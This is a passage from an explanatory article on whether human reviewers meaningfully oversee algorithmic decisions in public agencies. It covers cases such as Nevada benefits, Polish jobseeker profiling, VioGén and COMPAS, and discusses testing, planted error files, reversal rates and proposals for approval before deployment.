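Even a reviewer with full legal authority may find it easier to agree with an automated recommendation than to reject it. Under Nevada's plan, a referee who accepted the recommendation would only have to sign it, while one who disagreed would have to revise the document. The department would also investigate the discrepancy, which could add to the pressure to agree but could also reveal faults in the software.

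The EDPS describes similar pressure in Poland, where a program sorted jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Employment advisers could change the classification, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes. The EDPS recommends protecting reviewers from reprisals, giving them enough time and training them on examples of the system's failures. These measures may not be enough if reviewers share their employer's priorities. The EDPS also describes an EU experiment in which 1,400 professionals tended to put the company's interests before fairness.

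In Green and Chen's experiments, estimates improved when reviewers recorded a judgment before seeing the model's result. But this step uses up much of the time that automation saves, so it suits decisions that can wait.

An agency could also have two people check each refusal separately and reverse it only if both agree. In the benefits example, if their mistakes were independent, they would correct a quarter of the wrong refusals and reverse only 0.04% of the right ones, leaving about 379 errors instead of the 440 with one reviewer. In practice, both may make the same mistake when a document is misleading. Using two reviewers also doubles the work and leaves 375 people wrongly refused, compared with 250 when one reviewer can reverse a decision.

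Planted errors can show whether reviewers are paying attention. Airport security staff use a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds fake dangerous objects to X-ray images at unpredictable times and then shows staff whether they noticed them. A benefits agency could mix 100 invented files containing known errors in with real cases. If reviewers caught 50, the agency could estimate that they catch roughly 40% to 60% of errors of that kind.

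This would not reveal how often reviewers reverse correct decisions. Measuring that requires many test files without errors, because the difference between a 2% and a 3% reversal rate is, on average, only one file in a set of 100, compared with 20 in a set of 2,000.

Published reversal rates take less work to produce but are harder to interpret. When reviewers check every refusal in the example, they reverse 4.4% in the version that reduces errors and 5.35% in the version that increases them. A reader who assumed that more reversals meant better review would prefer the worse system. Very low reversal rates are also ambiguous. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, which could mean that the tool is accurate or that officers accept its recommendations uncritically. Reversal rates become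 informative if an independent panel also checks the reversals and the unchanged decisions, and the agency publishes how many of each the panel considered correct.

### Proof before deployment

Green argues that governments rarely ask for such evidence. He surveyed 41 official documents on human oversight, including laws, proposals and guidance. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for "meaningful" human input. He found that the policies were written on the assumption that oversight would be effective, and none required an agency to test how well people worked with an algorithm before adopting it.

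Green also objects that a promise of oversight leads people to accept flawed systems. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use it if it may not change any.

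Green's conclusion that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms now looks too general. He wrote before the Colorado trial, in which child-protection teams with a risk score made better decisions than teams without one. But the trial also supports his demand for testing, because nobody could have predicted its result from the teams' job descriptions.

One proposal would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it. It would ban some uses outright, however accurate the software. For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision requires.

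| | Little discretion needed | Much discretion needed |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm's help where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm's help where research shows a benefit |

If people would work with the algorithm, the agency would test the combination in a laboratory, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the system was used. Green models this requirement on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. After deployment, the agency would keep monitoring its staff, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

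In its 2025 recommendations, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supports public evaluation and approval of systems before deployment, outside audits of how far staff depend on the software, and publication of test results on human oversight. It also wants common standards for measuring whether oversight works. It says authorities should prohibit systems that violate fundamental rights rather than rely on reviewers to repair the damage.

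Huq would probably object to Green's starting point, which keeps decisions with people until an agency has shown that an algorithm helps. Existing human decisions do not have to pass the same test. If officials in the benefits example made 800 errors per 10,000 claims, and the new system with reviewers would make 440, there would be 360 avoidable errors for every 10,000 claims decided while the agency tested the system. Laboratory tests also leave out the evidence that reviewers gather themselves. An agency could address both problems by adding a limited, randomised field trial and measuring the errors of its existing procedure at the same time.
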